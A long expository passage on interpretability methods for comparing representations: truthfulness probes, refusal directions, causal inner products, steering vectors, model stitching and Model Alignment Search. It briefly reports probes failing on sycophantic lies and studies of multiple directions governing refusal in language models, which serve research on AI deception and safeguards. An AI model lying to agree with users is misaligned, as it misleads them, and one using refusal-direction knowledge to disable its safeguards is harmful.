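Work on lie detection shows a similar split between what can be read from a model and what has an effect. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell true from false statements in Llama 3.3 70B. Their data covered five kinds of truth, such as empirical facts, logical inferences and facts about fictional worlds, as well as several kinds of lying. Probes trained on any one kind of truth worked on the other four, but performed close to chance on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A single probe trained on all the data worked on every kind of truth and lie, so a general direction did exist, and the narrower probes did not capture it. Their failure on sycophantic lies therefore doesn't show that the model represents those lies separately.

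The researchers even found several general directions, by repeatedly removing the direction they had found from the activations and training another probe on what was left. The first five were orthogonal to one another, and each was accurate across all the domains. When used for steering, however, directions specific to one domain made the model more confident in correct answers, while the general direction made it slightly worse. As with concept vectors, the direction that generalised best did not have the most useful effect on the output.

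Ordinary cosine similarity between two probes was a mediocre predictor of how well one would work on the other's data (R² = 0.56). A version that takes into account how much the activations vary in each direction was almost perfect (R² = 0.98):

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

where Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test data. The difference between the two measures can be drastic. Take the probes (1, 5) and (1, −5), and suppose the activations have a standard deviation of 10 along the first axis and 0.1 along the second. The ordinary cosine is −0.92, so the probes point in almost opposite directions. The weighted cosine is 0.995, because both probes mostly read the first axis. In fact, the weighted cosine is simply the correlation between the two probes' readings. It predicts transfer well because it measures whether the features are active on the same inputs, and it doesn't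 test what later layers do with them.

### Orthogonal directions can still affect each other

If directions r and v are orthogonal, deleting v from an activation doesn't change how far the activation points along r, so researchers often treat orthogonal directions as independent. But later layers can turn the change along v into a change along r. For example, suppose a layer adds the first number of its input to the second, so (1, 1) becomes (1, 2). If we set the input's first number to 0, the output is (0, 1). The second number of the output drops from 2 to 1, even though the two axes are orthogonal.

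Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found this effect with two orthogonal directions that both influence whether a model refuses a request. Deleting either one changed how strongly the other appeared in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at each of those layers,

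cos(x, λ) = cos(x without μ, λ)  and  cos(x, μ) = cos(x without λ, μ)

Here x is the activation in a normal run, and "x without μ" is the activation at the same layer in a run where the researcher deletes μ at every layer. In practice the condition holds only approximately, and only for the prompts tested. Deleting a direction also shortens the activation, which slightly changes its cosine with every other direction.

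Wollschläger and colleagues searched for directions that satisfy this condition, found several that influence refusal, and concluded that refusal depends on more than one mechanism. The directions could still stand for the same concept. If an adder stored the same sum in two places and used both, changing one copy would not affect the other. The copies would be representationally independent, but swapping them would show that they hold the same number. Conversely, directions for two different concepts can affect each other because one concept causes the other, as when recognising a harmful request leads to a refusal.

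### The choice of inner product

Any angle depends on an inner product, a rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number. Cosine similarity normally uses the ordinary one, uᵀv. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that training gives us no reason to prefer it. A language model computes the probability of the next word y after a text x from the product of two vectors:

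P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y))

As in the two-layer linear network discussed earlier, we can multiply every γ by an invertible matrix A and adjust λ to cancel the change. The predictions stay the same, but the angles between directions can change. If A maps (a, b) to (a + b, b), the orthogonal directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (1, 0) and (1, 1), with a cosine of 0.71. Two models could therefore make identical predictions even if two concepts are orthogonal in one model but not in the other.

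Their solution is to choose an inner product that makes concepts orthogonal if they can vary freely of each other, such as male or female and English or French. Under some assumptions about the vocabulary, one such causal inner product is

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the vectors for all the words. In LLaMA-2 7B, the ordinary product gave similar results for most of the 27 concepts they tested, but it missed some relations. For instance, the direction from English to French had a low ordinary product with the direction from French to Spanish, and a high causal one. In Gemma 2B, the ordinary product failed to reflect the concepts' meanings, whereas the causal one still worked.

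This result applies to the vectors at the model's output. Park and colleagues did not study intermediate layers, where function vectors and most steering vectors are. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that whether an angle is meaningful depends on where one measures it. An attention head multiplies two vectors, the query and the key, and one can transform both without changing their product, much as in the example above. The transformation can change the angle between two keys, so that angle isn't a property of what the model computes. It doesn't change the residual stream, so it gives no reason to reject angles there.

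Later work used the causal inner product to study the geometry of categories and hierarchies. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argued that this work's orthogonality results are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. They found the same orthogonality in random, untrained vectors after rescaling the space by the covariance, so orthogonality between two concepts is weak evidence that the model has learned to keep them apart.

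Even with the right inner product, different directions can have the same effect. For a small enough steering vector v, the change in the output scores is approximately Jv, where the matrix J describes how sensitive the scores are to the activation. If v₀ lies in the behavioural null space, Jv₀ = 0, so v and v + v₀ have approximately the same effect. If v₀ is also orthogonal to v and ten times as long, the cosine between v and v + v₀ is about 0.1. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) compared steering vectors from two extraction methods and found little difference in the resulting text, although the cosines between the vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. However, two vectors that hardly steer the model would also produce similar text.

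Cosines are more informative only when they are very high. If two steering vectors have the same length and a cosine of 0.99, their difference is 14% as long as either vector, and adding either one should usually have much the same effect. At a cosine of 0.90, the difference is 45% as long. Function vectors, which can make a model produce an antonym, a plural or a translation, have an average cosine of 0.90 when they come from the same type of question.

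## What does it show when half of one model can be stitched to half of another?

A cosine can only compare directions in the same space, and separately trained networks don't share one. Model stitching gets around this by training a small layer to translate one network's activations into the other's. If the second network can finish the task from the translated activations, that suggests but doesn't prove that both networks represent the input in much the same way. Experiments that stitched together networks known to be different cast doubt on this inference.

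### How to stitch two networks

Suppose we have two trained image classifiers, a sender f and a receiver g.

1. Choose layer i of the sender and layer j of the receiver, usually at the same depth.
2. Keep the sender's layers up to i and the receiver's layers after j, and freeze all their weights.
3. Put a new layer T between them, so that the stitched network computes h(x) = g_{>j}(T(f_{≤i}(x))).
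4. Train only T.
5. Compare the stitched network's accuracy on new inputs with the receiver's own accuracy.

In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) call the difference between the receiver's accuracy and the stitched network's accuracy the stitching penalty. If the receiver is 95% accurate and the stitched network is 92% accurate, the penalty is 3 percentage points.

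T has to be simple, because a powerful layer could learn the task by itself. Researchers normally use an affine map, which multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds a constant vector. T applies the same map at every token in a transformer, or at every image position in a convolutional network, so it can recombine features but can't move information from one position to another.

There are three common targets for training T:

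| Target | Quantity to minimise |
|---|---|
| The correct labels | CE(h(x), y) |
| The receiver's outputs | CE(h(x), g(x)) |
| The receiver's activations (direct matching) | ‖T(f_{≤i}(x)) − g_{≤j}(x)‖ |

CE is the cross-entropy, which is high when the stitched network assigns a low probability to the target answer. Training on labels rewards any translation that leads to correct answers. Training on the receiver's outputs also rewards reproducing its mistakes and its uncertainty. Direct matching leaves out the output and trains the translation to reproduce the activation the receiver would have had on the same input, including the parts its later layers never use.

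In the earlier example, the sender's layer holds (s, n), the receiver's holds (s, 10m), and only s affects the output. CKA was 0.007, but a stitch that passes on s and sets the second number to zero has no penalty. Direct matching finds the same stitch, since nothing in the sender predicts m. The stitched network is therefore perfectly accurate, although the stitch leaves about 99% of the variance in the receiver's activations unexplained. So even with direct matching, the conclusion depends on whether one reports the accuracy or the matching error.

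### The case for stitching

*Understanding Image Representations by Measuring Their Equivariance and Equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2015) introduced stitching layers, trained on labels, to test whether two networks "capture the same visual information". According to Bansal and colleagues, Lenc and Vedaldi found that some early layers of a network for recognising places worked in AlexNet, a network for recognising objects.

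Bansal and colleagues used stitching to test whether successful networks all learn similar internal representations or each learn their own. Their results favoured similar representations. Networks that differed only in their random seed could be stitched at every layer with a penalty of at most about 3 points. The penalty was at most about 5 points when they stitched networks trained with labels to networks that had learned most of their features without labels. Even the early layers of a network trained only to tell animals from objects worked in a network trained to distinguish ten classes.

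They also argued that stitching has several advantages over CKA. A stitch can discard irrelevant parts of an activation, whereas CKA counts them. The stitching penalty is measured in percentage points, but the difference between a CKA of 0.8 and 0.9 is hard to interpret. Stitching also has a direction, so it can suggest that one representation is better than another. For example, the early layers of a network trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000 when stitched into it.

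CKA and stitching often disagreed. Between a network trained with labels and one trained mostly without them, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues produced such a disagreement on purpose in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021). They stitched a network to itself, starting with a stitching transformation T that changed nothing, and then trained T to lower CKA while preserving accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7 while accuracy hardly changed. Ordinary stitches between such networks had an average CKA of 0.92.

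CKA can also rise without any improvement in stitching. *What the Primary Lund Plane Omits* (2026) compared two networks that classify jets, which are sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. CKA between them rose from 0.76 to 0.93 with depth, but stitching worked about equally well throughout. How well it worked depended on the measure. The stitched network's retained AUC, an overall measure of how well it separates signal from background, was above 0.99 at every depth, but at a fixed rate of accepting signal, the network rejected less than half as much background as the receiver did alone.

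*Model Stitching* (Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues, 2022) found that a late layer of one small network could often be stitched to a much earlier layer of another with high accuracy. If networks gradually discard detail, a late layer shouldn't be able to supply what an early layer normally provides. Either late layers keep more detail than people thought, or the stitch produces activations that differ from the early layer's but still lead to the right answers.

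### A colour detector in a digit recogniser

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested stitching on networks they had trained to use different information. The images were handwritten digits on a different coloured background for each digit, such as red for every 0 and green for every 1, so a network could classify them by colour or by shape.

One experiment stitched a sender that relied on colour to a receiver that relied on shape. The sender was trained to name the background colour on images where the digit was random, and the receiver was trained to name the digit on images where the colour was random. The stitch was then trained on images where colour and digit went together. At every layer tried, the stitched network was more accurate than the receiver alone, which scored 97.8%.

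The sender might still have passed on some information about shape, even though its task didn't require it. Smith and colleagues therefore trained a sender on plain patches of colour and a receiver on ordinary grey digits, then trained and tested the stitch on the patches. The stitched network was 100% accurate at every layer, compared with 99.0% for the receiver on digits. The extra point means little, because telling ten colours apart is easier than reading handwriting. The important result is that the later layers of a digit recogniser classified a red patch as "0" even though it contained nothing shaped like a zero.

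They didn't even need a sender. For each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, they drew a random vector of the same size as the receiver's activations and made examples of the class by adding noise to it. They then trained a stitch from these vectors to an ImageNet classifier. This table gives the percentage of examples for which the top answer was correct, in this experiment and three others:

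| Sender and receiver | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Final layer | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random clusters to ImageNet | 4.77 | 4.11 | 96.59 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76.13 |
| ImageNet to birdsong | 15.40 | 19.00 | 25.00 | 46.20 | 75.60 | 88.40 | 77.98 |
| ImageNet to Stylized ImageNet | 58.39 | 58.61 | 61.53 | 65.31 | 70.43 | 74.34 | 60.18 |
| Stylized ImageNet to ImageNet | 10.61 | 11.23 | 17.60 | 30.26 | 45.45 | 49.17 | 76.13 |

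Each column shows where the stitched activations enter the receiver, and the baseline is the receiver's accuracy without a stitch. The birdsong network identifies ten kinds of bird from pictures of their recorded songs. Stylized ImageNet contains photographs with altered textures, so a network has to rely more on shape.

In another experiment, Smith and colleagues cut a digit recogniser in two and stitched it back together, but shifted the labels by one, so that a picture of a 7 counted as an 8. When they stitched it at the later layers, the network was about as accurate as the original. A network must represent a 7 and an 8 differently to tell them apart, yet by the usual standard this result shows that the two representations are compatible.

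Smith and colleagues' first experiment is the more worrying one because real data often contain several cues to the same label, and we seldom know which of them a network uses. It also stays close to the original method, which uses the receiver's own task. They acknowledge that most of their experiments depart from that method, and one could object that nobody would stitch noise to an image classifier in practice.

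### Why separate clusters are enough

Smith and colleagues think that these stitches work because the sender's activations form well-separated clusters, one for each class. T only has to move each cluster to a place where the receiver gives the desired answer. Suppose the sender's activation is (1, 0) for red and (0, 1) for green, and the receiver's is about (3, 1) for a zero and (−1, 2) for a one. The matrix

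T = [ 3  −1 ; 1  2 ]

sends red to (3, 1) and green to (−1, 2), so the receiver answers "0" to red and "1" to green. Exchanging the two columns reverses the answers. In general, if the activation space has at least as many dimensions as there are classes, an unrestricted affine map can almost always send the centres of the clusters to any points we like. Success on a ten-class task may therefore show only that the sender separates ten classes.

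To test this explanation, Smith and colleagues spread out the random clusters. As the radius of each cluster grew from 0.5 to 1.0, accuracy in a digit recogniser fell from 99.7% to 96.0%, compared with 98% for the receiver on its own. The drop is small, but it shows that adjusting the noise can make the same meaningless sender look compatible or incompatible.

The explanation also weakens a control that Bansal and colleagues used. To check that T was not learning the task by itself, they stitched an untrained network to a trained one and found a high penalty, especially at later layers. But when Smith and colleagues put patches of colour through an untrained network, the stitch was 100% accurate, because colours remain easy to tell apart after passing through random weights. They call the stitch and receiver together "a complex but fixed probe". Much like a successful probe, a successful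 stitch then shows that the label can be read from the sender's activations.

An improvement after stitching doesn't show that the sender has the better representation, because two networks can each improve with the other as sender. On images where colour and digit go together, the digit network improved from 97.8% to 99.9% with the plain-colour network as its sender, and the plain-colour network improved from 68.6% to 98.5% with the digit network as its sender. The digit network also improved to 99.5% when stitched to itself, so the stitch must do more than translate. Perhaps the stitch had learned to use the background colour, which the digit network ignores.

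### What a failed stitch shows

Some stitches failed. The sender trained on Stylized ImageNet reached only 49.17% accuracy in the ordinary ImageNet classifier, although stitching in the opposite direction worked from the third block on. The Stylized network was also less accurate on its own task, so the failure may have occurred because its classes were less well separated, rather than because shape-based features can't replace texture-based ones.

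A stitch can also fail because training didn't find a good T. When Smith and colleagues retrained one unsuccessful stitch from different starting weights, accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%. Csiszárik and colleagues had the same problem with some random starting points, but got consistently good results when they started from the direct-matching solution. They point out that a stitched network's accuracy is only a lower bound on what the best stitch could achieve.

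Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, are more willing to draw conclusions from a failed stitch. They think that a stitch trained on labels is too permissive to establish similarity, but that its failure can still be evidence of dissimilarity. A single failed run is weak evidence, but the inference seems reasonable if the stitch has failed from several starting points, including the direct-matching solution, and the sender's classes are well separated.

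### Does direct matching solve the problem?

Balogh and Jelasity's main proposal is to replace training on labels with direct matching. They trained ten convolutional networks (ResNet-18) and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. For each layer, they checked whether various scores rated the same layer as the most similar, first within one network and then between networks with different seeds:

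| Score | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Different seeds, ResNet | Different seeds, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, stitch trained on labels | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Accuracy, direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Matching error, direct matching | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |

When stitches were trained on labels, a layer often scored as more similar to some other layer of its network than to itself. To find out why, Balogh and Jelasity trained detectors to tell a receiver's normal activations from abnormal ones. For most pairs of layers, the detectors could distinguish the stitched activations from normal ones almost perfectly, even when the stitched network was very accurate. This supports the second explanation for why distant layers can be stitched, which is that the stitch finds unusual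 activations that lead to the right label instead of recreating the receiver's normal ones. Successful direct matches, by contrast, produced activations that looked normal.

Direct matching also rules out the strangest of Smith and colleagues' results. It can't shift the classes by one, because its target for a picture of a 7 is the receiver's own activation for that picture. It can't stitch random vectors either, because they have no corresponding input to run through the receiver to get a target.

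But it doesn't rule out the first result, in which colour and digit are correlated. Near the end of a digit recogniser, all zeros have similar activations. If every zero in the data is on a red background, a sender that detects only red can predict these activations quite well. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, confirmed this weakness with a different cue. They added coloured pixels to CIFAR-10 images, using a different colour for each class, and trained a sender that relied on the pixels so heavily that it was barely better than chance on ordinary images. Under all three training targets, including direct matching, this sender appeared highly similar to a normal network in the deep layers.

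### Stitching in both directions

Almudévar and Ortega, whose definition of functional similarity requires that neither layer hold information about the answer that the other lacks, show how stitching relates to it. Call the sender's layer Z₁, the receiver's layer Z₂ and the correct answer Y. If we allow only a certain family V of stitches, then

I_V(Z₂ → Y | Z₁) = max(0, lowest loss of a stitched network − loss of the receiver)

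The left side is the usable information about Y that Z₂ has and Z₁ lacks, given what the receiver's later layers and the permitted stitches can extract. A perfect stitch makes it zero, but shows nothing about what Z₁ has and Z₂ lacks. Almudévar and Ortega therefore require a good stitch in each direction and use the lower of the two results as the score:

S = min( accuracy of Z₁ stitched into network 2 / accuracy of network 2, accuracy of Z₂ stitched into network 1 / accuracy of network 1 )

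In 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 image classifiers, stitching in one direction often gave quite different results from stitching in the other, so testing only one direction would frequently have been misleading.

This still doesn't separate colour from shape. When Smith and colleagues stitched their colour network into the digit network, accuracy was 99.9%, compared with 97.8% for the digit network alone. In the opposite direction it was 100%, as it was for the colour network alone. The two-way score is therefore 1, which is correct under the definition, because colour and shape contain the same information about the label when every digit has its own colour. The definition also explains the stitches from late layers to early ones, since a late layer can lose a lot of detail and still keep everything that matters for the label.

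The analysis suggests that a more demanding task would improve the test. Almudévar and Ortega prove that layers that are similar for a detailed task are also similar for any coarser version of it, but not the reverse. When they checked this on images with 100 detailed classes that form 20 broad groups, nearly every pair of layers scored at least as high on the groups as on the classes. To find out whether two networks share a concept, we should likewise use inputs in which the concept varies independently of the cues that usually accompany it. For the digits, that means using random background colours, so that a sender that carries only colour would fail. But we have to know the rival cue in advance.

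### Inputs that the sender can't tell apart

Athanasiadis and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require us to name the rival cue. Ordinary stitching tests what they call forward compatibility, which means that the receiver can work with the sender's activations. They add a backward requirement: if the sender represents two inputs identically, the receiver should treat them alike too. The procedure has three steps:

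1. For each training image x, start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the sender's activation is almost the same as for x. Call the result x′.
2. Train the stitch on these new images, using the receiver's outputs or activations on x′ as the target.
3. Test the stitched network on ordinary images.

Suppose the sender recognises cats by a coloured pixel and the receiver recognises them by shape. The new image x′ has to contain the pixel but need not contain anything shaped like a cat. The sender responds to x′ as it would to a cat, while the receiver responds as it would to something close to noise. The stitch learns to map the sender's response to the receiver's, which is useless on real pictures of cats. If both networks rely on similar patterns, the receiver will also respond to x′ as it would to a cat, and the stitch will work.

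This can't work if the stitch is trained on labels, because x′ keeps the label "cat" whatever the receiver outputs. Athanasiadis and colleagues therefore used stitches trained on labels as a check. These stitches still worked with the new images, so the images had not simply lost their class information.

They then joined four senders to the same receiver: the receiver itself, a copy with a different seed, a network that had learned its features without labels, and the network that relied on coloured pixels. For each image, they measured how closely the stitched network's probabilities matched the receiver's. With ordinary stitching, all four looked similar to the receiver in the deep layers. With the new test, agreement fell more sharply from each sender to the next, and for the pixel-based sender it quickly dropped to chance.

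The new test also made it harder for the stitch to exploit cues that neither network had learned. In a second experiment, the researchers used a sender trained on ten different classes and added coloured pixels only when they trained and tested the stitch. Ordinary stitches relied on the pixels whichever target they were trained to match. With the new test, this reliance often fell almost to zero.

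A third experiment compared ordinary networks with networks made robust by adversarial training, which uses images with small changes designed to cause mistakes. Earlier work had used stitching to argue that the two kinds have similar representations, but the new test showed large differences between them. Two robust networks agreed more than any other pairing.

Of the three replies, this is the only one that experiments have shown to distinguish networks that use different cues for the same label. Its low scores are harder to interpret. Ordinary networks often respond strongly to patterns that look like noise to us, and these patterns vary between networks. Two networks could both recognise cats by their ears but differ in which strange images they detect ears in. A low score would then reflect their behaviour on inputs that never occur in practice. This might partly explain why robust networks,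 which have fewer such quirks, agreed more.

With one large vision transformer, the version that used the receiver's outputs failed even when the network was stitched to itself. The experiments cover only image classifiers. Researchers have begun to stitch language models, as in *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026), but they can't turn noise into suitable text in small steps, as they can with pixels.

### A stitch moves the whole layer

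Even a perfect stitch in both directions can't show that two networks share a particular concept. The two adders described earlier have identical hidden layers. Both record the sum of the first two numbers in h₁, but only one uses h₁ to compute its output. Since the hidden layers are the same, a stitch that leaves the activations unchanged works perfectly in both directions, and it also satisfies direct matching and the backward requirement.

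The stitch succeeds because it gives each receiver every number in the layer, including the ones that receiver uses. It discards the sender's later layers, so it doesn't test whether they would have used h₁. Telling the two adders apart requires swapping h₁ alone, as in the earlier test.

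## Can one concept be swapped back and forth between two models?

Swapping h₁ alone is enough to distinguish the two adders because both store the sum in the same neuron. Separately trained networks usually store the same variable in different directions, so the swap has to translate that variable and leave everything else unchanged. *Model Alignment Search* (MAS; Grant, 2025) does this by combining stitching with DAS. It moves information between networks, as stitching does, but it moves only part of an activation and checks the output against a prediction, as DAS does.

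### A counting task

Most of the experiments use small networks that count. The network reads between 1 and 20 object tokens and a trigger token, then has to produce one response token for each object and stop. The variable of interest is the count, which is the number of objects seen minus the number of responses given.

Grant compared transformers with recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry a single activation from each token to the next. All the networks were more than 99.99% accurate before the comparison. The main version of the task uses different tokens for objects and responses, while a second version uses the same token for both.

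### One rotation for each model

MAS learns a rotation for each model such that the first few rotated coordinates hold the count in both. To move the count from model A to model B, it computes

h_new = R_B⁻¹[ M R_A h_source + (I − M) R_B h_base ]

where h_source is an activation from A and h_base is one from B. R_A and R_B are the two rotations, each multiplied by a constant in case one model uses larger numbers than the other. M selects the shared coordinates, as in DAS. If A and B are the same model, this is the DAS formula. The models can have activations of different sizes, as long as the shared part fits into the smaller one.

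Suppose that A has seen five objects and its activation is (2.5, 0.7). Its first neuron rises by 0.5 per object, and its second holds something unrelated. B has seen two objects and its activation is (2, 1). B's count lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8), where its current value is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. MAS doubles A's 2.5 to get 5, then moves B's activation along (0.6, 0.8) until its value there is also 5. The result is

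(2, 1) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.8, 3.4)

The swap leaves B's value along the other axis, (−0.8, 0.6), unchanged at −1. B should now give five responses if the trigger comes next, or six if one more object comes first.

The same pair of rotations has to work for swaps in all four directions:

| Source | Base | Responses the base model should still give |
|---|---|---|
| A, after 5 objects | B, after 2 objects | 5 |
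| B, after 2 objects | A, after 5 objects | 2 |
| A, after 8 objects and 3 responses | A, after 2 objects | 5 |
| B, after 3 objects | B, after 9 objects and 2 responses | 3 |

The last two rows mix the two phases of the task to check that a count of five is the same whether the network reached it by counting up or down.

Grant trained the rotations on 10,000 swaps by gradient descent, averaging the error over the four directions and keeping the networks' weights fixed. A test swap succeeds only if the model gives exactly the right number of responses and then stops. The MAS score is the IIA of the worst direction. If three directions scored 0.97, 0.95 and 0.99 and the fourth scored 0.40, the average would be 0.83, but the MAS score would be 0.40.

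### Why swap within each model too?

The comparison between A and B also includes swaps within A and within B, to keep the rotations from relying on information that a network encodes but doesn't use.

In a simplified version of Grant's example, a network has three neurons: z is the number of objects seen, y is the number of responses given, and x is their sum. The network stops when y reaches z, and it never uses x. After eight objects and three responses, (x, y, z) is (11, 3, 8). We can compute the number of responses left as z − y = 5, as the network does, or as 2z − x = 16 − 11 = 5. A stitch could use either, because it only has to pass a 5 to the other network.

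A swap within the network distinguishes the two readings. Take a base run after two objects, where (x, y, z) is (2, 0, 2), and insert a count of five:

| What the swap sets to 5 | New (x, y, z) | Responses left (z − y) |
|---|---|---|
| 2z − x | (1.4, 0, 3.2) | 3.2 |
| z − y | (2, −1.5, 3.5) | 5 |

In the first row, part of the change goes into x, where it has no effect, so the network stops too early. Training on swaps within the model therefore favours z − y.

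Between recurrent networks trained on the same-token version, a map trained and tested in one direction could transfer the count, but MAS could not. MAS also failed when only one of the two networks was trained on that version. Grant suggests that the one-way map succeeds by discarding information that would interfere, as in the example, but did not test this explanation.

Another possible reason is that rotations are too rigid. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, had already found that DAS did poorly on single networks of this type. When they replaced the rotation with a more general invertible linear map, IIA rose above 95%. A rotation can only separate variables whose directions are at right angles, a limitation the general map doesn't have. But the general map also scored above 95% for a different algorithm, in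 which the network counts objects and responses separately and compares the totals. So it is unclear whether the same-token networks lack a common count or store it in a form that rotations can't isolate. A map flexible enough to find such a count also gives weaker evidence of which algorithm the network uses.

### When one system is out of reach

Sometimes researchers can record a system's activity but can't alter it, as is usual with brains. Grant simulated this by training the rotations without any feedback from swaps into model B. The resulting rotation for B failed when tested on such swaps, so a good result in the accessible model did not guarantee one in B.

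Adding a second training target recovered much of the lost performance. If a swap should leave B with a count of two, the target is an activation recorded from B when its count was two, and training rewards swaps that produce something close to it. Direct matching, which fits one model's activations to the other's on the same inputs, did little better than the rotations that had failed. The recordings helped because they represented the state the swap was supposed to produce.

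### Transformers that look alike but can't exchange a count

Swaps of everything relevant to the output worked between recurrent networks with different seeds. Swaps of the count alone worked between GRUs, one kind of recurrent network, trained on the main version of the task. Transformers gave a very different result. For the activations after the first layer of two transformers trained from different seeds, the measures were:

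| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| CKA | 0.96 |
| RSA | 0.78 |
| Two-way swaps (MAS) | 0.087 |

Grant and colleagues explain that in a recurrent network, only the current activation passes from one token to the next, so it has to contain the count. A transformer can attend to all the earlier tokens. Their two-layer transformers recomputed the count from those tokens at every step, adding 1 for each object and subtracting 1 for each response, and stopped when the total reached zero. A researcher can replace the activation at the current token, but at the next token the model counts the original objects again.

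They tested this by replacing the whole activation after the first layer with one from another run. The replacement did not change the transformers' behavior in 96.4% of trials, or in 94.9% for transformers trained with meaningless extra tokens among the objects so the count could not be inferred from a token's position.

These transformers could not have kept a running count in any case. Updating a count requires the count from the previous token, which only attention can bring over. But attention in each layer reads the previous layer's output, so each layer can carry the count forward by only one token. Two layers are far too few for sequences of up to 20 objects and as many responses. Language models can get around this by writing intermediate results into their text and reading them back.

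The score of 0.087 is low because there is no running count at this location to exchange. Swaps within a single transformer fail for the same reason, so the score doesn't show that the two transformers are different. They may well use the same algorithm, in which case the high CKA of 0.96 would reflect a real similarity. But the CKA score doesn't show that the two layers hold an interchangeable count.

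The transformers do share the value of each token. Grant swapped whether a token counted as +1 or −1 at the embedding layer, where the model first turns tokens into vectors. Two-way swaps scored 0.961. RSA rated the embedding layers as less similar than MAS did, so it was too low here, although it was too high for the other question.

### Numbers in different tasks

The two models don't have to perform the same task, as long as we can predict what each should do after a swap. Grant trained other recurrent networks on arithmetic. Each sequence begins with the number of operations and a starting value, followed by the operations with their results, such as "4 + 3 = 7, + 11 = 18, − 5 = 13". The network has to keep track of the current result and how many operations remain.

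In an arithmetic network, both the number of remaining operations and the current result could stand in for a counting network's count. If we insert a count of one as the number of remaining operations, the arithmetic network should perform one more operation and stop. If we insert it as the current result, the network should add the next number to 1.

The count was interchangeable with the number of remaining operations, but much less so with the current result. Part of the gap arose because results go up to 20, while there are never more than ten operations. Restricting the comparison to small results improved the score a lot, though it remained lower than for remaining operations. The networks therefore seem to use one kind of number for counting down and another for arithmetic. A probe could presumably read a "five" from either, which would make the two kinds look like the same concept.

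However, the test doesn't capture what a variable is about. One network's variable about objects and the other's about operations are interchangeable because later steps use both as the number of things left to do. That is the right result if the concept is "how many are left", but if it is "number of objects", the test has matched two different concepts. The same problem arises with the stitched colour and digit networks. If we told MAS to exchange the class label, swaps in all four directions could succeed even though one network detects colour and the other detects shape.

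Counts are at least harder to match by accident than separate classes. Grant and colleagues found that a recurrent network's activations move along a line as it counts. Rotating and rescaling a line preserves the order and relative spacing of its points, so MAS can't pair 20 counts arbitrarily. A stitch, by contrast, can map ten separate clusters almost anywhere.

### A test on language models

Grant also tried MAS on copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, a version of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained for reasoning. Some copies received further training on toxic text and others on nontoxic text. Grant wanted to know whether models of the same kind are easier to align than models of different kinds.

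Each model continued 1,000 short openings, some toxic and some not. The swap replaced part of the activation at every token up to a chosen point, since a language model, like the small transformers, can use earlier tokens. The base model then predicted the words the source model had written next.

A toxic and a nontoxic model could be harder to align than two toxic ones and still have the same concept of toxicity, because the swap transferred whatever helped to predict the next words, including the topic and the grammar. All the models also started as copies of one model, so they probably shared much of their geometry from the beginning. A direct test would transfer only toxicity and check that the base model continues its own topic in a toxic or nontoxic way.

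The evidence for MAS on a specific concept comes from small networks and tasks with exact answers, mostly with two seeds for each version. The researcher also has to guess the variable in advance. In an early version of the study, the swaps usually moved half of the smaller model's dimensions, which is a lot for representing a single number. Grant acknowledges that the shared part may include information the networks don't use, and suggests looking for the smallest part that works.

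Like DAS, MAS trains its maps to make the swaps succeed. Testing on new swaps guards against memorisation, but a map could still produce the right output through a mechanism the models don't normally use. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) studies how training objectives inflate the effects of learned subspaces, and compares each subspace's effect with the effect of swapping the whole activation.

### Do two models use the same algorithm?

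MAS needs a hypothesis about a variable, and for a complex task we may not have one. Sun and Toneva ask whether two models use the same algorithm, which they call interpretive equivalence, without first working out what the algorithm is. Their congruity score separated sorting from counting and GPT-2 from Pythia.

They define two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To allow for degrees of equivalence, they take the set of networks that implement each algorithm and measure how far any network in one set is from its nearest neighbour in the other. The distance is zero if the sets coincide.

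Nobody can list all these networks, so congruity works with samples:

1. Find the parts of each model that have no effect on the task.
2. Change those parts to create variants that should still use the same algorithm.
3. Draw two variants of each model. Check whether a variant of model 1 is at least as similar to the other variant of model 1 as to a variant of model 2, then make the same check for model 2.
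4. Repeat this n times and let s be the number of checks, out of 2n, in which a variant was closer to its own kind.

Similarity here means how well a linear map can predict each network's activations from the other's. The score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If the two sets of variants are indistinguishable, variants are closer to their own kind in about half of the checks, so s/n and congruity are both about 1. If variants are always closer to their own kind, s/n is 2 and congruity is 0. The average congruity of 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia means that variants were closer to their own kind in over 93% of checks.

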